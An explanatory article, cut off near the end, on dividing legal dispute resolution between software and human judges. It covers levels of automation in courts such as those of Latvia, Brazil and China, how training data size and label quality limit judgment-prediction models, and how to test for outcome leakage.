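# Dividing Dispute Resolution Between Data-Driven Systems and Human Judgement

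## Data-driven dispute resolution and the levels of human involvement

Data-driven dispute resolution is the use of software, much of it trained on past cases, to settle disputes or help people settle them. Courts, arbitration bodies and online marketplaces use such software to sort incoming claims, summarise evidence, predict outcomes, draft decisions and, in a few narrow fields, issue them. It grew out of online dispute resolution, the handling of disputes through software from filing to outcome, with or without a human decision-maker. Anyone who runs or regulates such a system has to decide how much of the work people should do.

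### One claim from filing to appeal

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, did human-resources work for a hospitality business that did not pay her. She claimed the money through Garfield AI, an AI-based law firm that the solicitors' regulator in England approved in 2025. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, Wandsworth County Court in London heard the case for three hours on 14 May 2026, awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400 in fees.

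At the filing stage, Garfield generated the letters sent before a claim and then prepared the court papers. Courts can also use software at this stage. In *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, Lauri, an adviser to Estonia's courts, describes programs that check consumer credit claims and collect missing information in child support cases before a judge sees the file.

The next task is sorting cases by which track they belong on and whether the court should take them at all. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes VICTOR, a system Brazil's Supreme Court built for this purpose in 2019. VICTOR flags appeals that may raise one of 28 recurring constitutional themes and returns "inconclusive" when it cannot classify an appeal with confidence. A civil servant makes the final decision in every case.

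Software can help with fact-finding by transcribing hearings, building timelines and comparing witness statements for contradictions. Garfield helped Camal Taquidir produce documents and prepare witness statements. None of this resolves conflicting testimony, and the firm still brought in a junior barrister for the trial.

A model trained on earlier claims could also have proposed an outcome by estimating her chance of winning. Chinese judges have a system of this sort, Same Type Case Reference, which retrieves comparable judgments and can suggest a result. At Wandsworth the court decided the claim after a contested hearing. If the business had not responded to the claim, the court could have given judgment against it for that reason, which is called a default judgment. Decision-making has been automated furthest in such cases.

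Language models can draft the reasons for a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) describes Learned Hand, a tool that uses samples of a judge's own writing to draft tentative rulings. The Michigan Supreme Court began using the same tool in 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal.

### Who decides, and whether the result binds

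In a negotiation, the parties decide the result themselves, and it binds them only if they make it a contract. A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one, so a mediated settlement also binds them only if they make it a contract. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide. The arbitrator's award is binding, and a court can set it aside only on narrow grounds. A court judgment binds the defendant even if the defendant never agreed to let the court decide, and the loser can usually appeal.

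These differences matter for automation because a party can refuse a poor settlement figure that software suggests in a negotiation, but has almost no remedy against a poor award. Refusal still depends on knowing what one is giving up. For this reason, Raymond (2015), in *The Dilemma of Private Justice Systems*, worried about online merchants' dispute platforms. A platform with detailed personal data could tailor its offer to each customer and set it well below what a court would allow, and the customer would never see the algorithm.

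### From fixed rules to language models

The older tools did not learn from past cases. In blind bidding, which American firms sold to insurers from the late 1990s, each side enters a secret figure and the software compares the two without assessing who is in the right. Suppose Camal Taquidir would have accepted £6,000, the business would have paid £5,600, and both had agreed beforehand to split any gap of less than 10 per cent. The software would have settled the claim at £5,800. If the gap had been wider, it would have revealed neither figure.

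Marketplaces such as eBay resolved disputes using rules that people wrote. If a buyer reports that a parcel never came, the system asks the seller for proof of delivery, and without proof the buyer gets a refund. Public bodies adopted the same general idea. Examples in *The New New Courts* (Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh, 2017) include a tribunal in British Columbia for claims of up to C$5,000 and Matterhorn, software that a few dozen American state courts used for traffic violations and outstanding warrants.

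Prediction models instead learn from past cases. A developer might gather ten thousand old debt claims and label each with the court's outcome. Training then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as often as possible. Given a new claim, the model returns a probability that the claimant will win. This is an example of legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting a tribunal's outcome from a text describing the case. The labels record what courts decided, whether or not they were right. If judges habitually upheld claims on loans that broke the lending rules, a model that matches every label will predict that such claims succeed. Ferrari and colleagues add that these systems cope badly with situations outside the established patterns.

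A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in a large amount of general text, so it needs no labelled debt claims for training. A clerk can give it the file and ask it in ordinary words to summarise the evidence, draft an order or predict the outcome. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. In a 2024 case, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, questioned three models ten times each about the phrase "physically constrained". The answers varied, but he still thought the models useful beside dictionaries. Models also invent things. In 2025 an appeals court in Georgia found that a trial court's order had relied on cases that do not exist.

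### Five levels of human involvement

The scale below runs from no machine help to full automation. At levels 1 to 3, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a decision takes effect.

| Level | Arrangement | A real system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides unaided | The Wandsworth trial, as the press described it |
| 2 | A person decides with machine research or summaries | Judge Newsom's questions to language models |
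| 3 | A machine drafts and a person signs | Learned Hand in Los Angeles |
| 4 | A machine decides and a person samples cases or hears appeals | Latvia's debt procedure, approximately |
| 5 | A machine decides finally | No court system with a confirmed example |

Pakistan's JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges that shares its name with the Ferrari article, also belongs low on the scale. At level 3, the American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026 with half a dozen civil judges, who must review and edit each draft before adopting it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, doubts that this is enough. He told the Los Angeles Times that a draft that arrives before the judge has formed a view "greatly influences" that view, even when a human clerk wrote it. The worry is automation bias,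 the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Latvia went further on 1 July 2026. The Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), a notice from the Latvian parliament, says that courts can now adopt these rulings "without individual assessment by a judge in each case". The news report in bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026), whose title means "Robots are coming for your debts", sets out the steps:

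1. The creditor enters the debtor's name and personal code, and the system fetches the address from state registers. It refuses the application if the debtor is dead, lives abroad or has no declared address.
2. The debtor receives a warning and has 30 days to pay or object, up from 14.
3. If the debtor stays silent, the system generates the ruling within seven days, under an electronic seal and with no judge's signature.

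The procedure covers debts of up to €15,000, and the courts had received more than 205,000 applications in the preceding year. If the debtor objects, the procedure ends and the creditor may then bring an ordinary claim, as the European e-Justice Portal explained before the reform. The procedure therefore fits level 4 only loosely, because a person becomes involved when the debtor objects, before the ruling, and hears a fresh case instead of reviewing the system's work.

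It is also unclear whether Latvia uses a system that learns from data. The term "neural networks" comes from bb.lv. The Saeima notes that judges already decided these cases on criteria clearly defined in the law, and ordinary programmed rules can apply such criteria.

Reports of machines at level 5 need checking against what the courts themselves say. The best known, the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), repeated a story from the magazine *Wired* that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge for small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the story misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition".

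Estonia does have a payment-order procedure that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) calls semi-automated, in which a computer issues orders for claims of up to €8,000 based on the information the parties supply. In *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, Luha counted 31,120 such matters, compared with 37,538 other civil matters. Kaupo Kruusvee, who chairs Tallinn Administrative Court, said in ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims* (June 2026), "Courts do not use AI to draft decisions." This may soon change, since Lauri lists initial judgment drafts as the next step.

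The Chinese city of Hangzhou is harder to classify. Ferrari and colleagues write that a "robojudge" there can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, but their source is another law review article, not the court. They also say Chinese systems still require human oversight in critical functions. Until the court itself describes a case that no human judge decided, Hangzhou is better placed at level 3.

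### How court systems differ

Brazil's judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year, and a central council governs the courts' technology. The council's Resolution 615, of March 2025, requires human review of any AI-generated text that goes into a decision and forbids judges from asking a model what to decide. The resolution therefore permits level 3 and forbids the levels above it.

China's courts also face heavy caseloads, but there the central authorities want uniform judgments and closer supervision of judges. Its national legal model, FaXin, alerts a supervisor whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and the record feeds into the judge's performance review. Judges still formally decide cases, but only disagreeing with FaXin can count against them, which pulls a level 3 system towards level 4. Another problem is that the judgments FaXin shapes become training data for its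 successors.

The United States has between 15,000 and 17,000 state and municipal courts and no single authority over them, so it relies on pilots and local rules. West Virginia's judicial commission, for instance, allows AI for research but not for reaching a conclusion on the outcome of a case. The two Baltic states have taken a narrower approach, automating all or nearly all of one simple procedure.

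### What automation gains and what it can cost

One argument for automation is that it could help people who now get no decision. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. A £400 fee can determine whether someone owed £7,000 makes a claim. The OECD's *Developing Effective Online Dispute Resolution in Latvia* also makes the case on cost and access, and adds the need to reduce the courts' workload. Software also applies the same rule to every case.

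But automated rulings raise concerns about responsibility, fair treatment and the chance to be heard. When no judge has looked at a ruling, it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake in it. A debtor who never opens the letter about the claim loses without being heard. A consistent system also repeats any mistake in its rules each time it applies them.

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh argue that faster dispute resolution need not be less fair. They argue that the assumption of a trade-off dates from the last quarter of the twentieth century, when American courts sent cases to mediation and arbitration largely to clear their dockets, and critics objected that weaker parties lost out. Software can give each party plain-language legal information that fits the case, at any hour and at little cost. It also records every step, so a court can see where people go wrong and redesign the process.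 They grant that relying on algorithms and data brings new dangers. Their article is from 2017, and much of it concerns what online courts could do.

Some later evidence supports them. Latvia more than doubled the debtor's time to object in the same reform that removed the judge's signature. In Los Angeles, the Superior Court and Stanford researchers are building a tool that checks whether default judgments are legally warranted. Ferrari and colleagues cite early results from 2025 in which the tool found errors in up to 10 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for human review, though they don't name the model. Some of that gap could be false alarms. Even so, a check that busy staff perform badly is a good candidate for software, and this one protects defendants who don't appear.

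ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports a contrary case from Estonia, where judges found the fast procedure unsuitable for consumer credit because lenders were using it to collect on loans that broke responsible lending rules. The procedure skipped the ordinary step in which the creditor files evidence and a judge assesses it, and borrowers who did not know the rules had no reason to object. The automated lending checks that Lauri describes would restore this scrutiny.

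## What more training data does and does not improve

Training a prediction model on more past cases generally improves it, but each addition helps less than the one before, and some errors remain at any size. Researchers have used very different amounts of data. In the 1950s they fitted a statistical formula to 14 US Supreme Court decisions on the right to counsel and tested it on 14 others (Cui, Shen and colleagues, *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2022). A Chinese dataset from 2018 has 1.7 million cases for training alone.

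### The learning curve

A learning curve is a plot of a model's error against the number of training cases. Its usual shape follows a short formula:

error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here n is the number of training cases and error(n) is the share of new cases that the model gets wrong. The term b·n^(−c) shrinks as n grows, where b sets its starting size and c sets how quickly it shrinks. The constant a is the error that would remain even with unlimited cases of the same kind.

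Take a = 0.15, b = 1 and c = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration.

| Training cases | Error above the floor | Total error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 27.6% | about 72% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 21.3% | about 79% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 18.2% | about 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 16.6% | about 83% |

Each tenfold increase in cases halves the part of the error above the floor. Going from 1,000 cases to 10,000 adds about six points of accuracy, while going from 100,000 to a million adds less than two. Accuracy in this model never exceeds 85 per cent, however many cases are added. But if the court stays at 10,000 cases and lowers the floor from 15 per cent to 10, accuracy rises to about 84 per cent, slightly more than a million cases would give with the old floor.

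### The Strasbourg results

Published results are rarely this tidy, because researchers seldom change only the number of cases. Studies of the European Court of Human Rights, for example, usually try to predict whether the Court found a violation of the human rights convention. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) lists a decade of these attempts. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues reached 79 per cent accuracy on 584 cases, half of them violations, with a support vector machine, an older method that looks for a dividing line between two groups of texts. In 2018 Medvedeva and colleagues applied the same method to about 11,000 cases and scored 74. A year later Chalkidis and colleagues used neural networks on about 11,000 cases and scored 82. Two studies from 2024, one of them with 20,000 cases, scored 69 and 71 with the language model BERT.

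The 79 is accuracy, whereas the 82 is an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted violations that were real with the share of real violations the model found. The 2016 sample also had only 584 cases, so chance alone can move accuracy by about three points either way. That would make 79 and 82 hard to tell apart even if they measured the same thing.

The mix of cases matters even more. When Visentin and colleagues reran the 584-case experiment in 2019 with a combination of models, they got 74 per cent on the article against torture, 78 on private life and 86 on fair trial. A dataset with more fair-trial cases would therefore score higher at any size. The later studies also changed the method, and may have differed in leakage (clues in the text that reveal the outcome). The series is therefore weak evidence of what another 10,000 cases would add.

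### Indian courts: which cases matter as well as how many

A better test keeps the model and the test cases fixed and changes only the training set. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) does this with a collection of 702,945 Indian cases, training models on four mixes of courts, each larger than the last. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, InLegalBERT, which had already been trained on Indian legal text, on cases decided between January 2020 and April 2024. The top row gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

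| Training courts | Training cases | Supreme Court | High Courts | Tribunals | Daily orders and district courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner outcome) | 0 | 68% | 53% | 53% | 62% |
| Supreme Court only | 20,712 | 89% | 77% | 65% | 78% |
| Plus High Courts | 283,457 | 89% | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| Plus tribunals | 368,639 | 89% | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Plus daily orders and district courts | 401,412 | 87% | 89% | 83% | 90% |

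Adding High Court cases made the training set almost 14 times larger but did not improve accuracy on Supreme Court cases. It raised accuracy by 13 points on High Court cases and by 14 points on tribunal cases. The model had not yet trained on any tribunal cases, so some of what a model learns from one court's cases applies to another's. Adding tribunal cases to the training set then raised accuracy on them by another six points.

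The extra cases made a larger model, XLNet Large, less accurate. Its accuracy on Supreme Court cases was 92 per cent when it was trained on that court's cases alone, but fell to 85 per cent when cases from the High Courts and tribunals were added. The bottom row of the table is less reliable than the others because the paper prints identical figures for two different versions of the all-courts training set, and one of them must be a mistake.

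The InLegalBERT model trained only on Supreme Court cases was 82 per cent accurate on an older test set, labelled 2019, and 89 per cent accurate on cases from 2020 to 2024. But the newer outcomes were easier to guess, because appellants won 68 per cent of those cases and only about half of the older ones. The higher score therefore doesn't rule out drift, the loss of accuracy as law and language change. The models' input also came from published judgments, so outcomes would probably be harder to predict when a claim is filed.

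### Chinese criminal cases: common and rare charges

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) gathered 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases in *CAIL2018*, with the facts, the charge, the law applied and the prison term. They trained three simple models on 1,710,856 of the cases and tested them on the rest. A small neural network was the best at naming the charge and was right in 97.6 per cent of cases.

That accuracy figure mostly reflects the common charges, because the ten most common make up 79 per cent of the dataset and the ten rarest make up 0.12 per cent. Xiao and colleagues also calculated macro-recall, which is the share of cases the model finds for each charge, averaged so that every charge counts equally. The neural network scored 21.4 per cent, because it did well on the common charges but missed most cases of the typical rare one. An older word-counting method had a lower accuracy of 94.0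 per cent but a macro-recall of 56.2 per cent. Both macro-recall scores overstate how well the models would do across all cases, because the researchers had already dropped every charge with fewer than 30 cases and every case with more than one defendant.

Zambrano tabulates four later studies, from 2019 to 2021, in which researchers tried a model on a version of CAIL2018 with 100,000 to 135,000 cases and again on one with 1.6 to 1.8 million. Accuracy on charges rose from 85–90 per cent to 96–98 per cent. Accuracy on prison terms was lower but rose more, from about 40 per cent to about 60. The F1 score averaged equally over all charges rose by at most four points, and in one study it fell by six. The two versions probably differ in their test cases too, so the extra data may not explain all of the gains. Even so, a model can keep improving on one question after it has stopped improving on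 another.

### A case where a tenth of the data was nearly enough

In *GLIER*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for a system that finds past Chinese criminal cases relevant to a new one, a different task from predicting the outcome. The system's mean average precision, which is high when relevant cases come near the top of the list, was 74.6 with 10 per cent of the training data, 75.7 with 30 per cent and 76.6 with all of it. Plain keyword search scored 58.4, so a tenth of the data brought almost nine-tenths of the total gain over keyword search.

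Li and colleagues suggest that a tenth of a large dataset is still a lot of text, and that Chinese judgments on the same charge repeat much of their wording. A third likely explanation is that another language model, ChatGLM, had already tagged the past cases with their charges and legal elements, which left the system less to learn. One measure, the share of all relevant cases that appear among the first five results, did keep rising slowly with more data. Li and colleagues think the extra data helped with unusual cases, which would fit the Chinese results on rare charges.

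### What pretraining changes

The models in the 2016 study started with no knowledge of language, so they had to learn both which words matter and how courts decide from 584 cases. A pretrained model has already been trained on a huge amount of general text. In the formula, pretraining mainly lowers b, so the model needs fewer labelled cases to get near the floor. It may also lower the floor, if the model can pick out facts in a long judgment that a word-counting method misses. On CAIL2018, for example, Zambrano lists a 2025 system that combined BERT with a large language model and reached 96 per cent on charges using 82,000 cases. Earlier models needed well over a million cases to reach that figure, though perhaps on different test cases.

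The largest recent effort is *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for which Hu, Xiao and colleagues built 2.73 million training examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The questions and answers came from Chinese court documents, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning. Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these examples raised its average score over eleven tasks from 0.641 to 0.779 in a test on 3,462 real criminal, civil and administrative cases. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a general model that Google released in November 2025, scored 0.747 without this training.

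Training on 2.73 million examples improved Qwen3-8B most at naming the right legal provision, raising its score from 0.315 to 0.689. Its score for naming the charge rose only from 0.960 to 0.974 because the general model was already nearly perfect at this, so a court that needs only the charge would gain very little from the extra training. Its score for working out what a civil defendant must pay rose from 0.708 to 0.724, still below Gemini's 0.757.

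The starting model mattered about as much as the examples. Hu and colleagues gave the same training to Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model of the same size, and its score rose from 0.337 to 0.645, roughly where Qwen3-8B began. The training method mattered too. Qwen3-8B reached 0.740 with ordinary fine-tuning on the 2.73 million examples, and 0.767 when the researchers adjusted the training so that the long reasoning no longer outweighed the short answer. A further stage of reinforcement learning produced the rest of the gain. They did not repeat the training with fewer examples, so it is unknown how many the model needed.

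More informative labels can also make up for a small number of cases. In 2024 the Indian researchers trained Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on the text of 138,321 judgments and then on 12,178 cases that legal experts had annotated with the decision and the reasons for it. They tested it on 3,044 cases with an even split of outcomes. When they asked only for the decision, it was right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When they trained it to give the reasons as well, it was right 76 per cent of the time. The explanations did not give Llama 2 an edge over older methods, since RoBERTa Large, a much smaller model built for classification, scored 78 per cent. The gain from richer labels matters for anyone with a small archive, such as the American Arbitration Association, whose AI arbitrator drew on about 1,500 awards.

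### What sets the floor

Wrong labels raise the error rate that remains however much training data is added, and people underestimate how common they are. The Indian researchers labelled their cases by searching the last 750 words of each judgment for words such as "allowed" or "dismissed", and flipped the label when "no" or "not" appeared nearby. The method is reasonable, since no one could label 700,000 judgments by hand. But a Supreme Court judgment that ends by recalling that the High Court "allowed" a petition could easily receive the wrong label.

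Reading an outcome correctly is hard even for people. Zambrano had third-year law students and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract custody outcomes from French appeal judgments, and checked both against his own reading. The students got about 94 per cent of the appeal outcomes right and the model 96 per cent. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent for the students and 83 per cent for the model on the trial court's earlier decision, which a judgment often mentions alongside several other rulings.

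Mistakes in the test labels distort a model's measured accuracy. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, and there are two possible outcomes, a model with true accuracy p will appear to have accuracy p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With 4 per cent of labels wrong, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will seem to be right about 87 per cent of the time. In the training set, random mistakes tend to cancel out as cases accumulate. Systematic mistakes, such as those made by a keyword rule that always misreads a certain phrase, do not cancel out, and the model learns to repeat them. It also learns to repeat a court's own errors, such as those the Los Angeles audit found in default judgments.

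Damaged text has a similar effect. The scores of the Indian researchers' models fell to between 64 and 75 per cent on ILDC, an older set of Indian Supreme Court cases. The researchers found that whoever prepared ILDC had replaced every "co." with "company" and every "no." with "number", which turned "concerned" into "companycerned" and "notation" into "numbertion". They blame such errors for the drop, which is plausible, but ILDC may also differ from their own cases in other ways.

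More training data also can't make up for facts missing from the input. In most datasets the input is the judge's summary of the facts, and Cui and colleagues list inadequate facts as one of the field's three main unsolved problems. In Zambrano's custody study, removing the parents' requests and the child's stated wishes from the input lowered the general model's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.61, while removing all the information on abuse, neglect, addiction and parental fitness made no real difference. If a court kept good records of parents' conduct but not of their requests, a model trained on those records would have a much higher error floor, and extra rulings would not lower it. The same problem arises when a model can read only part of a long document, as with the 512-token limit (a few hundred words) in Li and colleagues' system.

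Rarity isn't the only reason models predict some types of case poorly. The Indian researchers also tried to predict partial wins, which were 17 per cent of their Supreme Court cases, or about 4,600 training examples. Their models identified only about a fifth of the partial wins. Thousands of examples should be enough to learn something, so the category itself may be the problem. A partial win can mean that one appeal out of several succeeded, and the text may not make clear which.

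When judges decide like cases differently, a model that doesn't know who the judge is will make some errors however much data it is trained on. Suppose judges would split 70 to 30 on one case in five and agree on all the others. The best the model can do is predict the majority view, which will be wrong in 30 per cent of the disputed cases, or 6 per cent of all cases. In a 2020 study of the Strasbourg court that Zambrano cites, Medvedeva and colleagues predicted outcomes with 65 per cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Barale and colleagues found something similar in asylum decisions, where their model's F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when they kept only the cases of six judges who granted asylum very often or very rarely.

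### One model per judge

If judges differ consistently, a model trained on one judge's decisions should predict that judge's rulings better than a model trained on everyone's. Zambrano tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for these cases but does not rank them, so judges have a lot of freedom. He used Llama 3.3 70B to turn each judgment into yes-or-no facts and simple categories. Three standard methods (random forest, XGBoost and a support vector classifier) then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

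Thirteen judges had each made more than 300 rulings, and each got a specialist model. The general model was built from the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. Setting aside a fifth of the rulings for testing left roughly 250 to 660 to train each specialist model and about 9,600 to train the general one. French law forbids using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison, so the researcher replaced every name with a French dictionary word.

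On the judges' own cases, the specialist models beat the general model for all 13 judges with the random forest, by an average of about five points of F1, and for 9 of the 13 with each of the other methods. A few hundred relevant rulings were more useful for training than thousands from other judges.

The paper's headline comparison, 92.85 for the best specialist model against 82.63 for the general model, exaggerates the specialist's advantage. The two scores come from different methods and different test sets, with 63 rulings for the specialist and 2,376 for the general model. In a second run of the specialist's method, with the training data balanced differently, the same specialist, for a judge called Orillon, scored only 86.54, while the general model scored 88.59 on Orillon's cases.

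There are also two reasons to doubt that the judges' personal habits explain the whole five points. First, the specialist may have learned patterns in the court's cases rather than the judge's habits. The largest gap, more than 14 points, was for a judge in Besançon called Faubers, who made 549 of the 598 Besançon rulings in the data. The general model had at most 49 rulings from that city, and families or lawyers there may differ from those elsewhere. Second, siblings may have been split between the training and test sets, because each child counts as a separate ruling and Zambrano describes setting aside a fifth of the rulings, not a fifth of the cases. The specialist would then have nearly seen the answer for some test rulings, an advantage the general model never had on a specialist's cases.

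The judge effect is probably real but smaller than the study suggests. Where the law allows it, knowing how a particular judge tends to rule can help a party decide whether to settle. A court that wants to automate decisions has no reason to copy one judge's habits, but it can use disagreement between judges to identify cases that more data will not resolve.

### Plotting the curve on local cases

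None of the published figures can tell a court or platform where its own floor is. It can find out with the cases it already has:

1. Set aside a test set from the most recent cases. Put related claims, such as siblings or several debts of one borrower, on the same side of the divide. Have two lawyers check every label. With 2,000 test cases and accuracy near 83 per cent, chance moves the result by less than two points either way. With 63 cases it can be seven or more.
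2. Try a current general-purpose language model on the test set without any training. If it is already accurate enough, the project may not need a training set at all.
3. Train the chosen model on 1 per cent of the remaining cases, then on 10 per cent and on all of them, with a few sizes in between. For the smaller sizes, repeat the training with several random samples and take the average. Plot the error against the number of cases.
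4. Estimate the floor. Call the errors at the three main sizes e₁, e₂ and e₃. Because each size is ten times the last, the formula gives a = e₃ − (e₂ − e₃)² / ((e₁ − e₂) − (e₂ − e₃)). For the illustration above, with errors of 27.6, 21.3 and 18.2 per cent, this returns a floor of about 15 per cent.
5. Work out what more data would bring. In the illustration, going from 10,000 cases to 20,000 lowers the error by about 1.2 points, or 12 fewer mistakes in every thousand claims. Compare that with the price of 10,000 labelled cases.
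6. Draw separate curves for each type of claim and each outcome, including partial wins, since the average hides the rare ones.
7. Have the lawyers read a sample of the model's mistakes, perhaps 200, and note the likely cause of each.

The estimate in step 4 is sensitive to small chance errors. If the last error rate is measured half a point too low, the estimated floor drops from 15 per cent to under 13, and if it is half a point too high, the floor rises to nearly 17. The extra sizes in step 3 and a larger test set help reduce this sensitivity. The lawyers' reading in step 7 is a useful check, because if the floor is high, they should be able to find causes for it.

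| What the curves and the mistakes look like | What to spend money on |
|---|---|
| The error is still falling by a worthwhile amount | More cases of the same kind |
| The curve is flat and many "mistakes" are wrong labels | Lawyers to correct the labels, beginning with the test set |
| The curve is flat overall but a few claim types do badly | Cases of those types, from other courts if necessary |
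| The deciding facts are missing from the file | A better claim form, so that future files contain them |
| Judges decided similar cases differently | No more data; a person should decide these cases |

The Indian results show that adding cases from other courts can help where the model was weak and hurt where it was strong, so the separate curves from step 6 should be redrawn after each new source of cases is added.

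## Testing the model before and after it goes into use

If the test cases contain information that reveals their outcomes, the learning curve will overstate how well the model will perform on next year's claims. Four checks before launch guard against this. They should be done in order, because a good result on a later check means little if the model failed an earlier one.

### Hold out later cases

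Developers often set aside a random share of their cases for testing. A model tested this way may have trained on rulings from 2025 before it predicts rulings from 2022, but a model in real use can't learn from future rulings. Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones avoids this.

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. They trained decision trees on the 80 per cent of cases that began earliest and tested them on the rest. At each filing, the model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. When it looked up similar cases or a judge's record, it could use only cases that had ended before the new one began. Developers can easily overlook this restriction, because a database built today includes results that nobody knew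 when the case began.

A court that splits its claims by date and tests the model on last year's claims should wait until nearly all of them have closed. The recent claims that have already ended are mostly the quick ones, and Lera and colleagues found that long cases are harder to predict from the first filing onwards, so testing earlier would probably make the model look more accurate than it is.

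### Use only documents that existed before the decision

Leakage occurs when a model is given information that would not have existed before the decision. The usual source is the judgment itself, because courts publish judgments but rarely claim forms. In 2023 Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers presented as predicting court decisions. Only 12 (7 per cent) did so. Most of the others took their input from the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), which summarises the review, adds that accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made real forecasts.

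A keyword search can show whether test documents contain the answers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, gave nine language models court decisions from five European countries and asked them to sort the documents, for example into Dutch judgments and advisory opinions. A search for the category names in the first 1,500 characters was right on 96 per cent of the Dutch documents, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Ovcharov masked the names, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8 per cent to 52.3, while Claude Sonnet 5, which had scored about as well before the masking, barely changed.

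Sorting documents is easier than predicting outcomes, but the same check works for both. If a search for words such as "dismissed" predicts outcomes more accurately than always guessing the most common one, the input contains information about the outcome that the model should not have.

### The UK Employment Tribunal study

Leakage is usually subtler than a printed label. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) traced it through judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often settles several claims, so they predicted the outcome of each claim separately, 33,158 in all.

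For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of around 60 words. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. The models had to predict a win, a loss or another result, such as an order for more evidence. DeepSeek v3.1 labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments.

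The test claims still contained clues to their outcomes. Two reviewers with legal training looked for these clues, and at least one of them found some in 289 claims, about a quarter. Many were phrases that a judge writes only after reaching a view, such as "claimant failed to". All the standard classifiers scored higher on the claims with clues, except one that counted single words and so could not pick up phrases.

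The best classifier counted three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek flag any of the classifier's 5,000 phrases that might disclose the result, and it flagged 200. They then removed the flagged phrases in different ways. The scores below are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over the three outcomes.

| Who or what made the predictions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Phrase classifier, nothing removed | 0.623 |
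| Same classifier, with the 200 phrases hidden at testing | 0.609 |
| Classifier retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Classifier trained on the 200 phrases alone | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, shown five examples | 0.54 |
| Two legal experts given the same inputs | about 0.51 |

A classifier given only 4 per cent of the phrases, all of them suspected leaks, scored higher than the experts. Retraining without those phrases lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaks when they are present but can still draw on useful signals without them, so researchers can keep using published judgments if they audit them first.

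The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the list of 200 phrases is rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, and DeepSeek's verdict matched the professor's on only 53 per cent of them. One phrase the researchers give as an example of a leak, "unauthorised deduction from", could be a worker's own description of unpaid wages on the claim form. The list probably misses other leaks. A judge who has decided against a worker may also choose facts that support the decision, and removing phrases cannot correct for that choice. The one-point loss is therefore best read as a minimum.

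Courts are better placed than researchers to run this test, since they hold the claim forms and the replies. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues ran an equivalent test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and performance fell when they used documents from before the judgment. Watson and colleagues point out that such documents may also contain less of the relevant information, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. The cause doesn't matter to a court choosing a system, because it will get the lower performance either way.

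### Language models that already know the result

A large language model's training data can leak the outcome of a test case, because judgments are public and the data may include the ruling.

Models know a great deal of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a test built from American court opinions, in which a model must choose from five options what a cited case decided. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But a model can know the cases without relying on that knowledge. When the researchers disguised the cases, the specialised decision models in the test lost between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

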